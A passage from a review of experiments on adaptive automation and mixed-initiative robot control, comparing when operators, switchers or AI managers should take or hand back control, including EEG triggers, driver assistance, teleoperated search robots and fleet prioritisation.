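People with a button rated their workload 13 points higher than partners on the same schedule, a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Their fuel-tank error was 43% higher. Both differences were statistically significant. The people with the button did worse even though they could choose when to get help, which is good evidence that making that decision was a burden in itself.

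In the EEG experiment, neither workload nor performance on the three tasks differed significantly between people whose own EEG triggered the program's switches and people whose switches followed someone else's EEG. The one exception was among people whose questionnaire answers suggested that they trusted automation too readily. They recalled fewer instrument readings than less trusting people did when the switches followed someone else's EEG, but not when the switches followed their own.

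When Bailey and colleagues compared the EEG group directly with the button group, the only significant difference was that the EEG group rated its workload lower (58.6 against 73.5). They saw this as a distinct advantage of brain-based switching. But the lower workload seems to come simply from not having to decide when to switch, since all three groups without a button gave ratings near 60, including the two yoked groups, whose automation followed another participant's schedule. If so, a much cruder trigger than an EEG could provide the same relief. The direct comparison is also weaker than the yoked ones, because the two groups came from separate experiments and their amounts of automation were not matched.

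*Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), the journal version of the same work, also reports that people recalled instrument readings better when EEG signals switched control than when they switched it themselves with a button. The difference in the NASA version, 68% against 64%, was not significant, so it deserves little weight.

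### Taking a task and giving it back

Bailey's button only switched automation on, and the computer switched it off after ten seconds. A supervisor that takes over a robot also needs a rule for returning control. In another NASA project, Montgomery (2001) tested rules for switching in both directions in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*.

Seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs between an upper and a lower limit, reset any of four gauges that rose too high, and clicked on a bar whenever it turned red. A computer could take over the gauges, and each student tried five arrangements for switching control. In one, the student pressed a key to hand over the gauges and pressed it again to take them back. In the other four, the computer took the gauges when the student's performance slipped, judged either by the reservoirs alone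 or by all three tasks together. In two of these, the student decided when to take the gauges back, and in the other two, the computer returned them once the student's performance had recovered.

The arrangement made no difference to how well students controlled the reservoirs, their main task, but it did affect the gauges. Students who controlled the switching themselves left the gauges to the computer for about 19 screen updates per session and dealt with 86% of the gauge alarms. When the computer decided when to take the gauges, based on evidence from all three tasks, and the student decided when to take them back, the figure was 95%. Responses to the red bar were also faster, at 1.38 seconds compared with 1.50. These gains coincided with far more automation. The computer controlled the gauges for an average of 53 updates under the arrangements in which only the takeover was automatic.

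Automatic switching also confused students about who had control of the gauges. Montgomery counted how often they pressed a gauge key while the computer was in charge, as a share of the updates in automation. The rate was 1.4% when students did all the switching, 6.1% when the computer took control and the student took it back, and 9.4% when the computer did both. Students lost track even though a tone and a message announced every automatic switch. A stray key press did no harm in this task, but in the warehouse it could mean an operator steering a robot that the supervisor is already steering, which is the conflict for control that Flemisch and colleagues describe.

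The scoring makes it hard to say which arrangement was best. Students earned 20 points for each gauge they reset by hand and nothing for those the computer reset. The students with the key scored highest, with 1,714 points, and the arrangement that dealt with most alarms scored lowest, with 1,367. When Montgomery added an estimate of the points for the computer's resets, the two scores were nearly equal, at 1,872 and 1,869. So the students who refused help weren't necessarily misjudging their need for it. A warehouse that rewarded operators for the jams they cleared by hand would give them the same reason to refuse the supervisory AI's help.

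### Suggesting a switch or imposing it

Montgomery's second experiment, with 18 students, added a form of operator approval. The computer determined when control of the gauges should switch and sounded a tone, but the student had to press a key to make the switch. If she ignored the tone and kept performing poorly, the display changed colour from white through blue, green and yellow to red. When students made each switch, transfers in both directions produced fewer stray key presses than automatic takeovers in one direction, whereas they had produced more in the first experiment, where the computer made the switches. Pressing the key seems to have helped students remember whether they or the computer controlled the gauges.

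*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) compared suggestions with orders more directly. Forty novices directed simulated air traffic while also monitoring a gauge. The computer used their performance on the gauge to measure workload and decide when the traffic task should switch between manual and automated control. It suggested each switch in one trial and imposed it in the other. Depending on the group, the automation gathered information, analysed it, made decisions or carried them out. A control group had no automation.

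Clamann expected that having to answer the computer's suggestions would hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, since those tasks already demand the most thought. He found no sign of this. During automated periods, people performed significantly better when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it.

That result favours operator approval, but the measure may be biased towards it. In the suggestion condition, participants could influence which periods were automated. Someone who accepts help only when she is ready for it will do well during the automated periods, even if she refused help she badly needed a few minutes earlier. Performance over the whole trial would be a fairer test of who should decide.

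Approval also fails if the person never answers. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports how often that happened in a computer game in which 50 people each worked with an AI agent to sort deliveries in an office. Ten people played in each of five conditions, for three eight-minute trials. With no autonomy, the agent only followed commands. With low autonomy it asked the player what to do, with moderate autonomy it proposed an action and waited for approval, and with high autonomy it acted and then informed the player. In the fifth condition, the agent switched between these levels by fixed rules. For example, it asked when it was unsure which label the player needed and fetched the label when it was sure.

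The low-autonomy agent asked 2,181 questions over its 30 trials, or about nine a minute, and players reacted to 27% of them. The moderate agent made 1,134 proposals, and players accepted 66%. Some players said they missed messages because they were concentrating on their own part of the job. These figures are relevant to the response rate in the comparison of warning and acting, but failure to answer questions about labels is weak evidence of how often people would fail to respond to collision warnings.

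The doorbell was the closest thing to an emergency in the game. If nobody answered it in time, the team lost the delivery, and players often couldn't see it because the game showed them only what was in front of their character. Teams accepted significantly more deliveries under high autonomy and under the changing rules, both of which let the agent answer without asking. Under moderate autonomy, the agent also detected the bell but had to wait for permission to answer it.

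Teams with the rule-switching agent averaged 220 points overall, against 211 with high autonomy and between 197 and 206 in the other conditions. The researchers describe these teams as the best performers, but none of the differences was significant. The nine-point gap between the top two conditions is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and an experiment would need around 250 people in each condition to detect a difference that small reliably. No condition let players set the agent's level of autonomy, so the experiment compares changing autonomy with fixed autonomy and does not show who should change it.

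### Which takeovers people accept

A design that prevents accidents in a simulator is of little use if drivers switch it off in their own cars. In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) tested drivers in a moving simulator under three conditions. When a driver's behaviour didn't suit the traffic, the computer sounded a warning, acted by itself or gave no support, depending on the condition. Warnings and automatic action both helped to prevent accidents, but warnings failed when drivers disregarded them.

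Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept a system that blocked a dangerous lane change, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did. The simulated computer never misread the traffic or the driver, so drivers can't have resisted because they had experienced false takeovers. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

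In the office game, players wanted the agent to answer the door without asking. But when the high-autonomy agent asked them to change what they were doing, they answered only 22 of its 140 requests, and several complained that such requests interrupted their work. One player was annoyed by a request to answer the door because she was already on her way.

An obvious remedy is soft protection, which drivers can override. Inagaki (2011) points out in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that drivers sometimes prefer it to hard protection. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) reports a further simulator experiment, which compared a warning with a takeover that drivers could override. Both were effective, but the warning sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and the takeover could be less effective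 when a driver who was unsure of the situation drew the wrong conclusion.

Acceptance in a simulator may also differ from acceptance on the road. Inagaki notes that ordinary drivers rarely see emergency braking at work, so they have little chance to learn how it behaves. A participant who has watched it prevent several crashes in an afternoon knows far more about it than most car owners do.

People can be glad to give up authority when the decision is a chore. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), participants assembled a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant played by an experimenter. The experiment varied who decided which team member would fetch each kit of parts and which would build it. In one condition the participant assigned all the tasks, in another the participant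 chose their own and the robot assigned the rest, and in a third the robot assigned them all. The robot always decided the order of the work.

Participants preferred to leave the assignments to the robot, although the researchers had expected them to like the shared arrangement best. The more authority participants had, the less smoothly the team worked and the less they wanted to work with the robot again. The robot was also better at the job, since scheduling under tight time limits is a hard mathematical problem and an algorithm can find a near-optimal answer in seconds. A poor assignment slowed the team somewhat but put nobody in danger, so the result supports letting a program distribute routine work among robots but is much weaker evidence about emergency stops.

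Different measures of satisfaction can also favor different methods within a single experiment. Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025), in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, had 27 people assemble gearboxes with a robot over four trials. The robot changed its speed automatically for some participants, based on how close they were to it, while others set its speed with buttons and the rest worked with it at a constant speed. Participants with automatic speed changes finished fastest in every trial and reported more "flow", or absorption in the task. Those with buttons felt more autonomy but found the task more demanding. Both groups had a better experience than the group with constant speed.

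With about nine people per condition, even fairly large differences could be due to chance in who ended up in which group. The researchers call the study exploratory and see no consistent case for either design. Based on these results, an employer who cares most about speed could choose a different design from one who cares most about workers' sense of control.

### Why the results disagree

Having a say in switching made the work harder in Bailey's experiment but was associated with better performance in Clamann's. The effort that switching took may partly explain the difference. Bailey's participants got only ten seconds of automation per press, so they had to keep deciding whether they needed it again. Most had it on only about 7% of the time, so they got little help for that effort. In Clamann's experiment, the computer did the monitoring and participants only had to respond to it. An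 operator may therefore be able to keep the final decision without much extra workload if a program alerts her when a decision is due.

Bailey and colleagues also found support for the effort explanation in how often people pressed. Those who pressed most often had the largest joystick errors and reported the highest workload, and the researchers concluded that managing the automation had distracted them. But the causation could run the other way, because people who were struggling would also press more often. A better test would vary how long the automation lasts after each press. If the burden comes from repeated decisions, it should shrink when each press keeps the automation on for five minutes. Bailey and colleagues suggest that further research study longer periods.

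The kind of automation also affects workload, so effort alone can't explain every conflicting result. In *What to Automate* (2013), system-invoked automation reduced workload for people who received auditory alerts but increased it for people who received automated driving. The workload effect found in an experiment that automates only one task may therefore not hold for system-invoked automation in general.

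The quality of the trigger is another likely reason. In Montgomery's second experiment, some automatic takeovers and signals came as soon as performance crossed a limit, while others came only if it stayed beyond the limit for two consecutive screen updates. Students averaged 1,577 points with the slower rule and 1,377 with the faster one, a significant difference. The scoring still rewarded manual work, and the slower rule left more of it to the students, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Even so, a program that reacts to every brief dip will interrupt people who were about to recover by themselves.

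Differences in trigger quality also cast doubt on some of the earlier evidence for EEG switching. Bailey and colleagues explain that the experiments that showed better performance compared a trigger designed to steady people's engagement with one designed to push it to extremes. Such a comparison can show that a bad trigger does harm, but not that a good one is better than letting people decide.

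The gearbox robot's trigger was much simpler, since a sensor can measure the distance between a person and a robot directly. Bailey's program had to infer engagement from brain activity, and Clamann's had to infer workload from a gauge. System-invoked automation gave the fastest work in the gearbox study but no clear gain in performance in the other two. These results are consistent with measured events being better triggers than inferred states of mind, though the studies differ in many other ways. They suggest that, in the warehouse, a supervisor that stops robots when people come too close deserves more confidence than one that takes robots away from an operator because she seems overloaded.

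A design that lets people decide when to get help also relies on them knowing when they need it. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this in two main studies with 902 participants (*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, 2019). People and an image-recognition program sorted photographs, choosing from ten possible categories for each one. In some conditions people could pass individual photographs to the program, and in others the program could pass them to people.

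A person and the program together did better than the program alone when the program decided what to delegate, even if the person was not very good at the task, but they did not when the person decided. The researchers taught some participants a sensible rule, to answer when certain and delegate when uncertain. Participants followed it diligently but improved only slightly, because they were often certain of wrong answers and uncertain of right ones. Dislike of the program did not explain why people delegated poorly.

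A hypothetical example shows how much the pair's accuracy can depend on how well the operator judges her own. Suppose she can correctly identify 70 of 100 objects in camera images and the supervisor can identify 80, and their errors are unrelated. The operator keeps the 50 images she feels surest about and passes on the rest. If her confidence is a perfect guide, she gets all 50 right and the supervisor gets 40 of the others, for a total of 90. If her confidence has no connection with her accuracy, she gets only 35 right and the total is 75, which is less than the 80 the supervisor would have got alone, even though she followed the rule exactly.

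Poor self-knowledge could also explain why Bailey's participants rarely used the available automation, and why Gombolay's were more likely to give themselves too much of the work when their teammate was a robot than when the whole team was human. But a preference for doing things by hand could explain both results too. The difference matters for training, because encouragement might overcome reluctance but would do little for an operator who is willing to delegate and doesn't know when to.

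The program's better delegation depended on conditions that a supervisor may not have. Its score for each possible answer worked as an estimate of the probability that the answer was right, and the photographs came from the same large collection that its developers had used to train it. Participants also faced no danger. A supervisor that encounters an unfamiliar object, such as the coat on the hook, may give the wrong answer a high score and so not consult the operator.

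## Trials in which robot and operator can both seize control

It is simpler for a supervisor to watch the robot than to guess at the operator's state of mind from a workload gauge or an EEG. If the robot is approaching its destination more slowly than it should, whoever is driving may be in trouble, and the other party can take over. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a program built on this idea for robots that search disaster sites. Both the program and the operator may change who drives at any time, without asking.

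The robot had two levels of autonomy. In teleoperation, the operator drove it with a joypad while watching video from its camera. In autonomy, she clicked on a point on a map and the robot drove itself there. She could switch between them by pressing a button, and the program, a "control switcher", could do so too. The switcher is a small supervisor with one subordinate machine.

### How the switcher works

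A route planner supplies the standard of good progress. It finds the shortest path to the goal on a stored map and reports how fast the robot should be moving along it. It ignores obstacles that are not on the map, so its speed is an optimistic upper limit. The switcher subtracts the robot's actual speed towards the goal from the planner's speed to get an error, *e*, and then smooths it:

*E*ₜ = 0.06*e*ₜ + 0.94*E*ₜ₋₁.

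The newest reading counts for only 6% of the average, so a brief slowdown barely changes it. A stationary robot has an error of 0.1 metres per second, the largest the switcher registers. If a robot that was keeping perfect pace suddenly stops, the average takes 20 updates to pass 0.07, the value that Chiou and colleagues used to define a large error.

The researchers chose both numbers by replaying recordings of an earlier experiment in which only operators could switch. They searched for the values that best reproduced the operators' timing, and penalised switches that no operator had made. The switcher therefore imitates the operators' timing, even if they should have switched at other times.

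The first version switched whenever the average passed the threshold, and in a pilot test it did so far too often. The final version uses fuzzy logic, which sorts errors into overlapping classes, and follows three rules:

- if the error is small or medium, leave the driver in control;
- if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch;
- if the error is large but the robot is reversing, don't switch, because the driver is probably backing out of trouble.

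The switcher applies the same rules whether the operator or the robot is driving. It turns on autonomy if the operator neglects a stationary robot, and gives control to the operator if bad sensor readings leave the robot stuck. It assumes, without checking, that the other party is willing to take over and can do better. An alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen announce the switch, and the operator can reverse it at once with her button. After a couple of seconds, the switcher can reverse her decision.

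### A gain in simulation

Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back. In one area, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser scanner. In another, operators had to compare pairs of rotated shapes on cards and were told to prioritize the cards over driving. Each person completed one run with mixed control and one in which only the switcher could change the driver. Chiou and colleagues took the results for operator-only switching from runs the same people had done seven months earlier.

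| Average per run | Only the operator switches | Both can switch | Only the switcher switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Time for each set of cards | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Changes of driver | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Mixed control was 11% (44 seconds) faster than operator-only switching and felt easier, and both differences were significant. Collisions did not differ significantly. But the switcher made on average only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes of driver, and none for four of the 16 participants, which is very little intervention to explain the time difference. The switcher may have helped even when it did not intervene, since most participants said they trusted it to get a neglected robot moving, which left them free to concentrate on the cards. All participants also did the operator-only run first,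 so they had more practice when they tried mixed control.

The comparison between the other two arrangements is fairer because the researchers varied their order. Operators finished 18 seconds sooner when they could also switch than when only the switcher could, though they found the work slightly harder. As in Bailey's button experiment, deciding when to switch seems to be a burden, but here it came with better performance.

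### How much training operators need

In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019) tested the effect of practice directly, again in simulation. Ten people used mixed control and ten used operator-only switching. They trained for 20 to 25 minutes, until they could finish an obstacle course within a time limit without a collision, then drove the same search mission five times.

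Both groups were still improving at the end. Average times fell from 290.8 to 280.1 seconds with operator-only switching and from 291.5 to 281.6 seconds with mixed control. An experimenter who was an expert with the system took about 272 seconds. A session of about 75 minutes was therefore too short for the participants to reach their best, although they were within about 3% of the expert's time. The researchers recommend training people to a set standard rather than for a set time, and where possible until their performance stops changing.

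The two groups performed equally well in both the first and the last run. By the fifth run, the standard deviation of times within each group was only about six seconds, so an advantage close to 44 seconds would have been obvious. Chiou and colleagues conclude that learning explains part of the earlier gain from mixed control.

They also suggest that people learned to rely on the switcher, because the mixed-control group answered more shape questions correctly in the fifth run (8.5) than in a test without driving (6.6), while the other group showed no significant change. This evidence is weak, because the mixed-control group had more room to improve and still scored lower than the other group, which went from 9.0 to 9.4.

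The study is also limited as a guide to emergencies because participants knew that sensor noise and shape questions were coming, though not exactly when. An operator who has driven the same mission five times may still be slow to react to something nobody has warned her about.

### The same switcher on a real robot

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin also tried the switcher on a real robot in a university building. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part before, steered it along a corridor and through three search areas, looking for hazard signs and for toy animals that stood for victims. A box not on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office. Each volunteer used teleoperation, operator-only switching and mixed control, in varying order.

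Operator-only switching was fastest, at 328 seconds, followed by mixed control at 350 and teleoperation at 366. Only the difference between operator-only switching and teleoperation was significant. Workload was also lowest with operator-only switching, at 25.9, compared with 29.9 for mixed control, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from the switcher, but it did not reproduce the advantage found in simulation.

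Chiou and colleagues still see a use for mixed control when the operator can't take or hand over control herself, for instance if the robot has lost its connection or she is ill. Such cases may well be the best argument for giving a supervisor the right to act, but none of these experiments included one.

### Why operator and switcher reverse each other

The researchers blame the disappointing result on conflict for control, in which the operator and the switcher keep taking the robot from each other. The switcher measured progress on the assumption that the robot would go to the centre of each office. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, which the switcher registered as a loss of progress, so it turned on autonomy. Operators who had not finished took the robot back, but the error then built up again and the switcher could take over once more. The same thing could happen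 while an operator was struggling to squeeze past the box.

The number of switches fits this account. The driver changed 15.1 times per run with mixed control and 9.1 times with operator-only switching. The switcher made 3.4 of the 15.1 changes, so operators made about 11.7, or 2.6 more than when only they could switch. That is roughly the increase we would see if operators reversed three out of four of the switcher's interventions. Runs with more interventions also took longer, but that could be because struggling operators triggered more of them.

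In these trials, only one party drives the robot at a time, and conflict arises because both have an equal right to change the driver. This differs from the conflict that Flemisch and colleagues describe, in which two parties steer at once, and from the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, in which pilots received contradictory commands. When a warehouse operator takes back a robot that stopped for a coat, this helps only if the operator keeps control. With this switcher, the operator keeps control only until the error builds up again. Neither party can settle a disagreement about where the robot should go, because the other can always undo the decision.

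Each extra switch also gives the operator another chance to lose track of who is in control. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) note in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that such mistakes are more likely when a system can change mode automatically. This fits the stray key presses in Montgomery's experiment.

### Ways to settle the conflict

The easiest remedy is a delay after each switch, but the switcher already had one and it did not prevent the conflict, probably because an operator needs more than a couple of seconds to read a sign or get through a doorway. A longer delay might outlast the disagreement, but it would also block urgent takeovers. The drifting warehouse robot reaches the person in four seconds, so a supervisor with a ten-second delay would need an exception for emergency stops.

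Another remedy is to find out what the operator is doing. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, added two sources of information to the switcher. A webcam tracks the operator's head to estimate whether she is attending to the screen. A second program infers where she is heading from the robot's angle and its distance to each possible goal. The new switcher then works through a ranked list of rules, and the first that applies decides:

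1. If she isn't attending and the robot is driving itself, leave it in autonomy.
2. If she isn't attending and the robot is in teleoperation, switch to autonomy if it is moving or she doesn't seem to be exploring.
3. If she is exploring by teleoperation, leave her in control.
4. Otherwise, apply the old rules about progress.

The robot and operator no longer have equal rights in every situation. An operator who is attending and exploring keeps control of the robot even if she makes no progress towards the goal, and the robot can't hand control to one who is looking away unless she asks for it. This comes close to Flemisch's rule that nobody should have more authority than ability. The drawback is that a robot whose own navigation has failed stays in autonomous mode until the operator looks up or takes control herself.

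Thirteen people tried the old and new switchers in a simulated disaster site. With the new switcher, collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23 per run, and the number of people who had none rose from five to ten. Panagopoulos and colleagues also report significantly fewer conflicts for control, but no significant difference in completion times. These results show that a switcher works better when it has information about what the operator is doing. Since nobody in this experiment used operator-only switching, the results don't establish that the switcher should have the right to switch.

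Panagopoulos and colleagues also describe schemes in which the parties negotiate. In one, when one party proposes a change of control, the other must agree before it happens. In another, the operator and the program bargain, and their willingness to concede depends on time. Requiring consent would stop the reversals, but like operator approval, it fails when the operator doesn't answer.

Designers can also avoid handovers by combining the robot's and operator's commands. In *Sharing but Not Caring*, Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025) compared this with switching control of telepresence robots, which let a person move around a distant place remotely. In one version the robot drove itself while the user adjusted its path, and in the other the user switched between direct and automated control. Across two studies of 20 people each, combining commands was no less efficient than switching,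 but it did not significantly reduce task load. Only the user could switch, so the studies don't show what happens when the robot can too.

*SAPS* (2026) applies the combined approach to robot arms. Fourteen people used a gamepad to guide a simulated arm and a real one through tasks such as stacking cups, while a program blended their commands with those of a pretrained AI model 15 to 20 times a second. The experiment compares blending with teleoperation and full autonomy but, again, not with switching by the machine. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) finds that existing methods still often lack smooth handovers that take account of the situation.

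### Managers that learn who should drive

A more drastic way to prevent the conflict is to let neither driver decide who drives. In *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) gave that decision solely to an AI "manager", which watches a human driver and an automated driving system and chooses which of them controls the car. All the results come from a two-dimensional simulation with a simulated human driver.

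At each time step, the manager receives an image of what each driver can perceive, along with details such as the weather and the distance to the goal. A neural network estimates the value of putting each driver in control, and the manager picks the higher. It learns by trial and error from a single reward at the end of each run:

- 100 − *s* − *d* if the car reaches its goal;
- −100 − *s* − *d* if it doesn't.

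Here *s* is the number of time steps and *d* is the number of immediate reversals, in which the manager switches drivers and switches back at the next step. A safe trip of 165 steps without reversals scores −65. A crash after 83 steps and one reversal scores −184.

The researchers impaired the drivers' perception with fog, darkness, blocked sensors or an inability to detect cars of a certain colour. In some runs both drivers could still cope, in some only one could, and in others neither could. Whenever at least one driver could avoid a crash, the trained manager avoided it. A manager that chose at random every 10 to 40 steps had up to 26 avoidable collisions in a single test condition. Random choice is easy to beat, though, and a fixed rule such as "use the automated system in fog" would have been a harder test.

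The penalty for switching was also mild. The manager lost one point for an immediate reversal, the same as for one extra time step, and nothing for other changes of driver. At a T-junction with fog and a colour-blind driving system, it averaged 30.6 ordinary changes and 16.5 immediate reversals per run, even when either driver could have made the trip safely alone. At ten steps a second, which the paper's examples imply, such a run lasts less than 20 seconds, and no person could drive with control changing hands that often. In the same conditions at a crossroads, the manager made no changes, so the problem depends heavily on the situation.

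The simulated human can cope because Fuchs and colleagues explicitly assume that both drivers stay as aware as they can and are always ready to take control. Real drivers need time to take over from automated driving, and de Winter and colleagues cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly they do it. The simulated manager also has a fairly direct view of each driver's blind spots, whereas a real one would have to infer from outside whether a person looking at the road with a clear view had noticed the car ahead.

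*Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023), an intermediate version, still has the manager choose at every step between drivers that move differently through a simple grid. In the next version, *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024), the manager chooses a driver at the start and then intervenes only if the car goes too fast, gets too close to another vehicle or crashes. After a speed or distance violation, it can switch drivers or keep the same one. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, minus a penalty of at most 1 that grows with the violations. The penalty weights are 5 for speed, 20 for distance and 75 for a collision, so the manager learns to prefer a driver that speeds to one that gets too close to other vehicles.

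When one simulated driver was flawless, the manager learned to rely on that driver, which an engineer could have arranged without a manager. The manager was more useful when both drivers had weaknesses. With a human who saw poorly at night and a driving system that missed cars of certain colours, it completed 54% more right turns and 175% more left turns than the better driver alone, because the two tended to fail in different situations.

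Waiting for a violation reduces the number of handovers but makes each one more urgent. Fuchs and colleagues point out that the mistake that causes a collision, such as failing to slow down, happens some time before the impact. A simulated driver can start braking at the next step, a tenth of a second later, but a person who needs several seconds to understand the situation might take over too late to prevent the collision. They leave experiments with real people to future work.

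## Fleet studies of who picks the robot that needs help

Those simulated managers had one car and two possible drivers, whereas a fleet operator is one person responsible for many robots. She can help only one robot at a time, so someone has to decide which comes first.

### When requests outrun the operators

Suppose each of the warehouse's 40 robots needs help three times an hour and each request takes an operator 45 seconds. The 120 requests an hour then add up to 90 minutes of work, which keeps the two operators busy 75% of the time. Even if requests arrive at random, the average wait is less than a minute, and the order in which operators answer them hardly matters.

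If a shared cause, such as a failing wireless network, tripled the rate, the fleet would make 360 requests an hour with every robot running, and the two operators could answer only 160. Because a waiting robot makes no new requests, the queue would level off after about a quarter of an hour, with roughly 18 robots running, two getting help and 20 waiting. A robot would then wait about seven and a half minutes for its 45 seconds of help. Driverless taxis in San Francisco had a backlog of this kind during a power cut.

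The order now matters. Suppose one robot has stopped in the main aisle with four others stuck behind it, while another has stopped alone in a dead end. The six robots lose a total of 315 robot-seconds if the operator starts with the main aisle, and 495 if she starts with the dead end. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a general rule for simple cases like this. The operator should answer the most important request first if every request takes equally long, only she can resolve it, and the machines have nothing else to do while they wait. The rule gets more complicated if a machine can solve its own problem after asking, because it may be better to leave that machine alone for a while.

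Emergency stops can't wait in this queue, but it settles how long each robot stands still afterwards.

People find it hard to spread their attention over a fleet. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, had 16 people direct simulated robots that fetched objects from a building. Each person worked with fleets of two, four, six and eight robots, gaining a point for each object collected and losing one for each robot still inside after eight minutes. Scores were highest with four to six robots and lower with eight. A person with eight could have matched the six-robot score by leaving two outside, but only three people used fewer robots than they had. The others tended to send in too many and then spend the last minute trying to get them out.

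### Copying the operator's own choices

If people choose well among a few robots and badly among many, a program might learn from the easy case and apply the lesson to the hard one. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, built such a program. It assumes that an operator gives each robot's situation *s* a score φ(*s*) for how useful it would be to take over there, and that she picks robot *i* with probability

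exp φ(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp φ(*s*ⱼ).

The program records which of four robots an operator controls at each moment, and trains a small neural network to produce scores that make her choices likely. If the four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the model gives her a 61% chance of picking the first and a 22% chance of picking the second. In a larger fleet, the program scores every robot and switches her to the one with the highest score.

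The researchers compared this with a simpler method that learns to distinguish situations in which the operator took over from those in which she didn't. The simpler method treats every robot she left alone as needing no help, when she may have been busy with one that needed it more. Both methods learned from a simulated operator with four robots and then chose among 12. The scoring program matched the simulated operator's choice 79% of the time, and the simpler method only 32%.

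Twelve people then tried it in a video game in which robots had to cross three rooms full of hazards. Each person managed 12 robots, sometimes choosing freely which one to control and sometimes letting the program switch to a new one every 15 time steps. Teams scored significantly higher when the program chose, and people rated the robots easier to guide (4.5 out of 7, against 2.9). A pilot test had used a form of operator approval, in which the screen highlighted the suggested robot and the person made the choice. Users tended to find the suggestions confusing and preferred automatic switching.

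This is direct evidence that a program can choose the machine better than an overloaded human, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from good choices. Automatic switching also made people move on regularly and spared them a decision, and making that decision was a burden in Bailey's button experiment. A third condition that switched people to robots at random would have separated the effect of good choices from the other two. In a very small test on real hardware, one of the researchers drove laps with up to three little robots and again did better when the program chose.

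The program also scores each robot independently. That suits robots in separate rooms but not a warehouse, where a robot stuck in the main aisle can block the four behind it. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) raises a related objection. When a robot needs physical help, someone has to walk to it, and each rescue changes that person's distance to the other robots. People may not choose well in that situation even with a small fleet, so their choices are a poor model to copy.

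Ji and colleagues instead use a program to calculate the human's route. It values each stopped robot by the extra distance the robot could travel if someone helped it, and accounts for the time each walk takes. The program looks for the route with the highest total value and plans again as robots move and fail. On a simulated farm, the work was finished sooner and the human spent less time working than with simpler methods. The human could still ignore the advice, but nobody tested what happens if she does.

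### Ranking robots that are still learning

A robot can also learn from a takeover. In a method called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), a robot acts, a human shows it what to do in the situations it gets into, and a program trains it on the growing collection of examples. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) extended the method to many robots that share a few humans, and compared this arrangement to the remote help that Amazon, Waymo and Zoox use.

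At every time step, their program gives each robot a priority. An operator who starts steering a robot stays with it for a minimum time, and longer if it still ranks high. She then moves to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help even if an operator is free.

The researchers' preferred ranking, C.U.R., puts robots in this order:

1. robots that have failed and can't continue without a reset;
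2. robots whose control program is uncertain what to do;
3. robots at high risk of failing soon.

For an initial period, however, it leaves the failed robots where they are while the humans spend their time on demonstrations that will improve the whole fleet.

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots learning with help from ten operators, using an expert control program in place of the humans. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. They compared C.U.R. with resets alone, random choice, and rankings based on two earlier methods. They measured "return on human effort", roughly the number of tasks completed per unit of human time. C.U.R. scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives, and its fleet completed more tasks than the others throughout training.

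The comparison looks different after training, when the researchers ran the robots for another 10,000 steps with resets but no steering to see how much each fleet had learned.

| Tasks completed after training | Random choice | Ranking by uncertainty | C.U.R. | Expert program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 746 | 618 | 771 | 894 |
| Four-legged walking | 207 | 257 | 257 | 293 |
| Turning a cube | 7,360 | 3,032 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

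With about the same amount of human time, random choice trained robots to walk on two legs nearly as well as C.U.R. did, and trained them better on the cube task. Ranking by uncertainty did much worse than random choice on the cube task, though it may also have used less human time. The strongest argument for C.U.R. is therefore that it kept the fleet working during training, while its advantage in choosing which robots to teach is much less clear.

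The number of human operators also mattered. A single operator for 100 walking robots did almost nothing but reset them, because they fell faster than she could put them back. Ten operators gave the best return on human effort, and increasing the number from 25 to 50 made little difference.

In a test on four real robot arms that pushed cubes, two of the researchers acted as operators. C.U.R. did better, but only by a small margin, partly because people, unlike the expert program, choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. A robot that learns from them becomes uncertain which action to copy, and asks for help when either would do.

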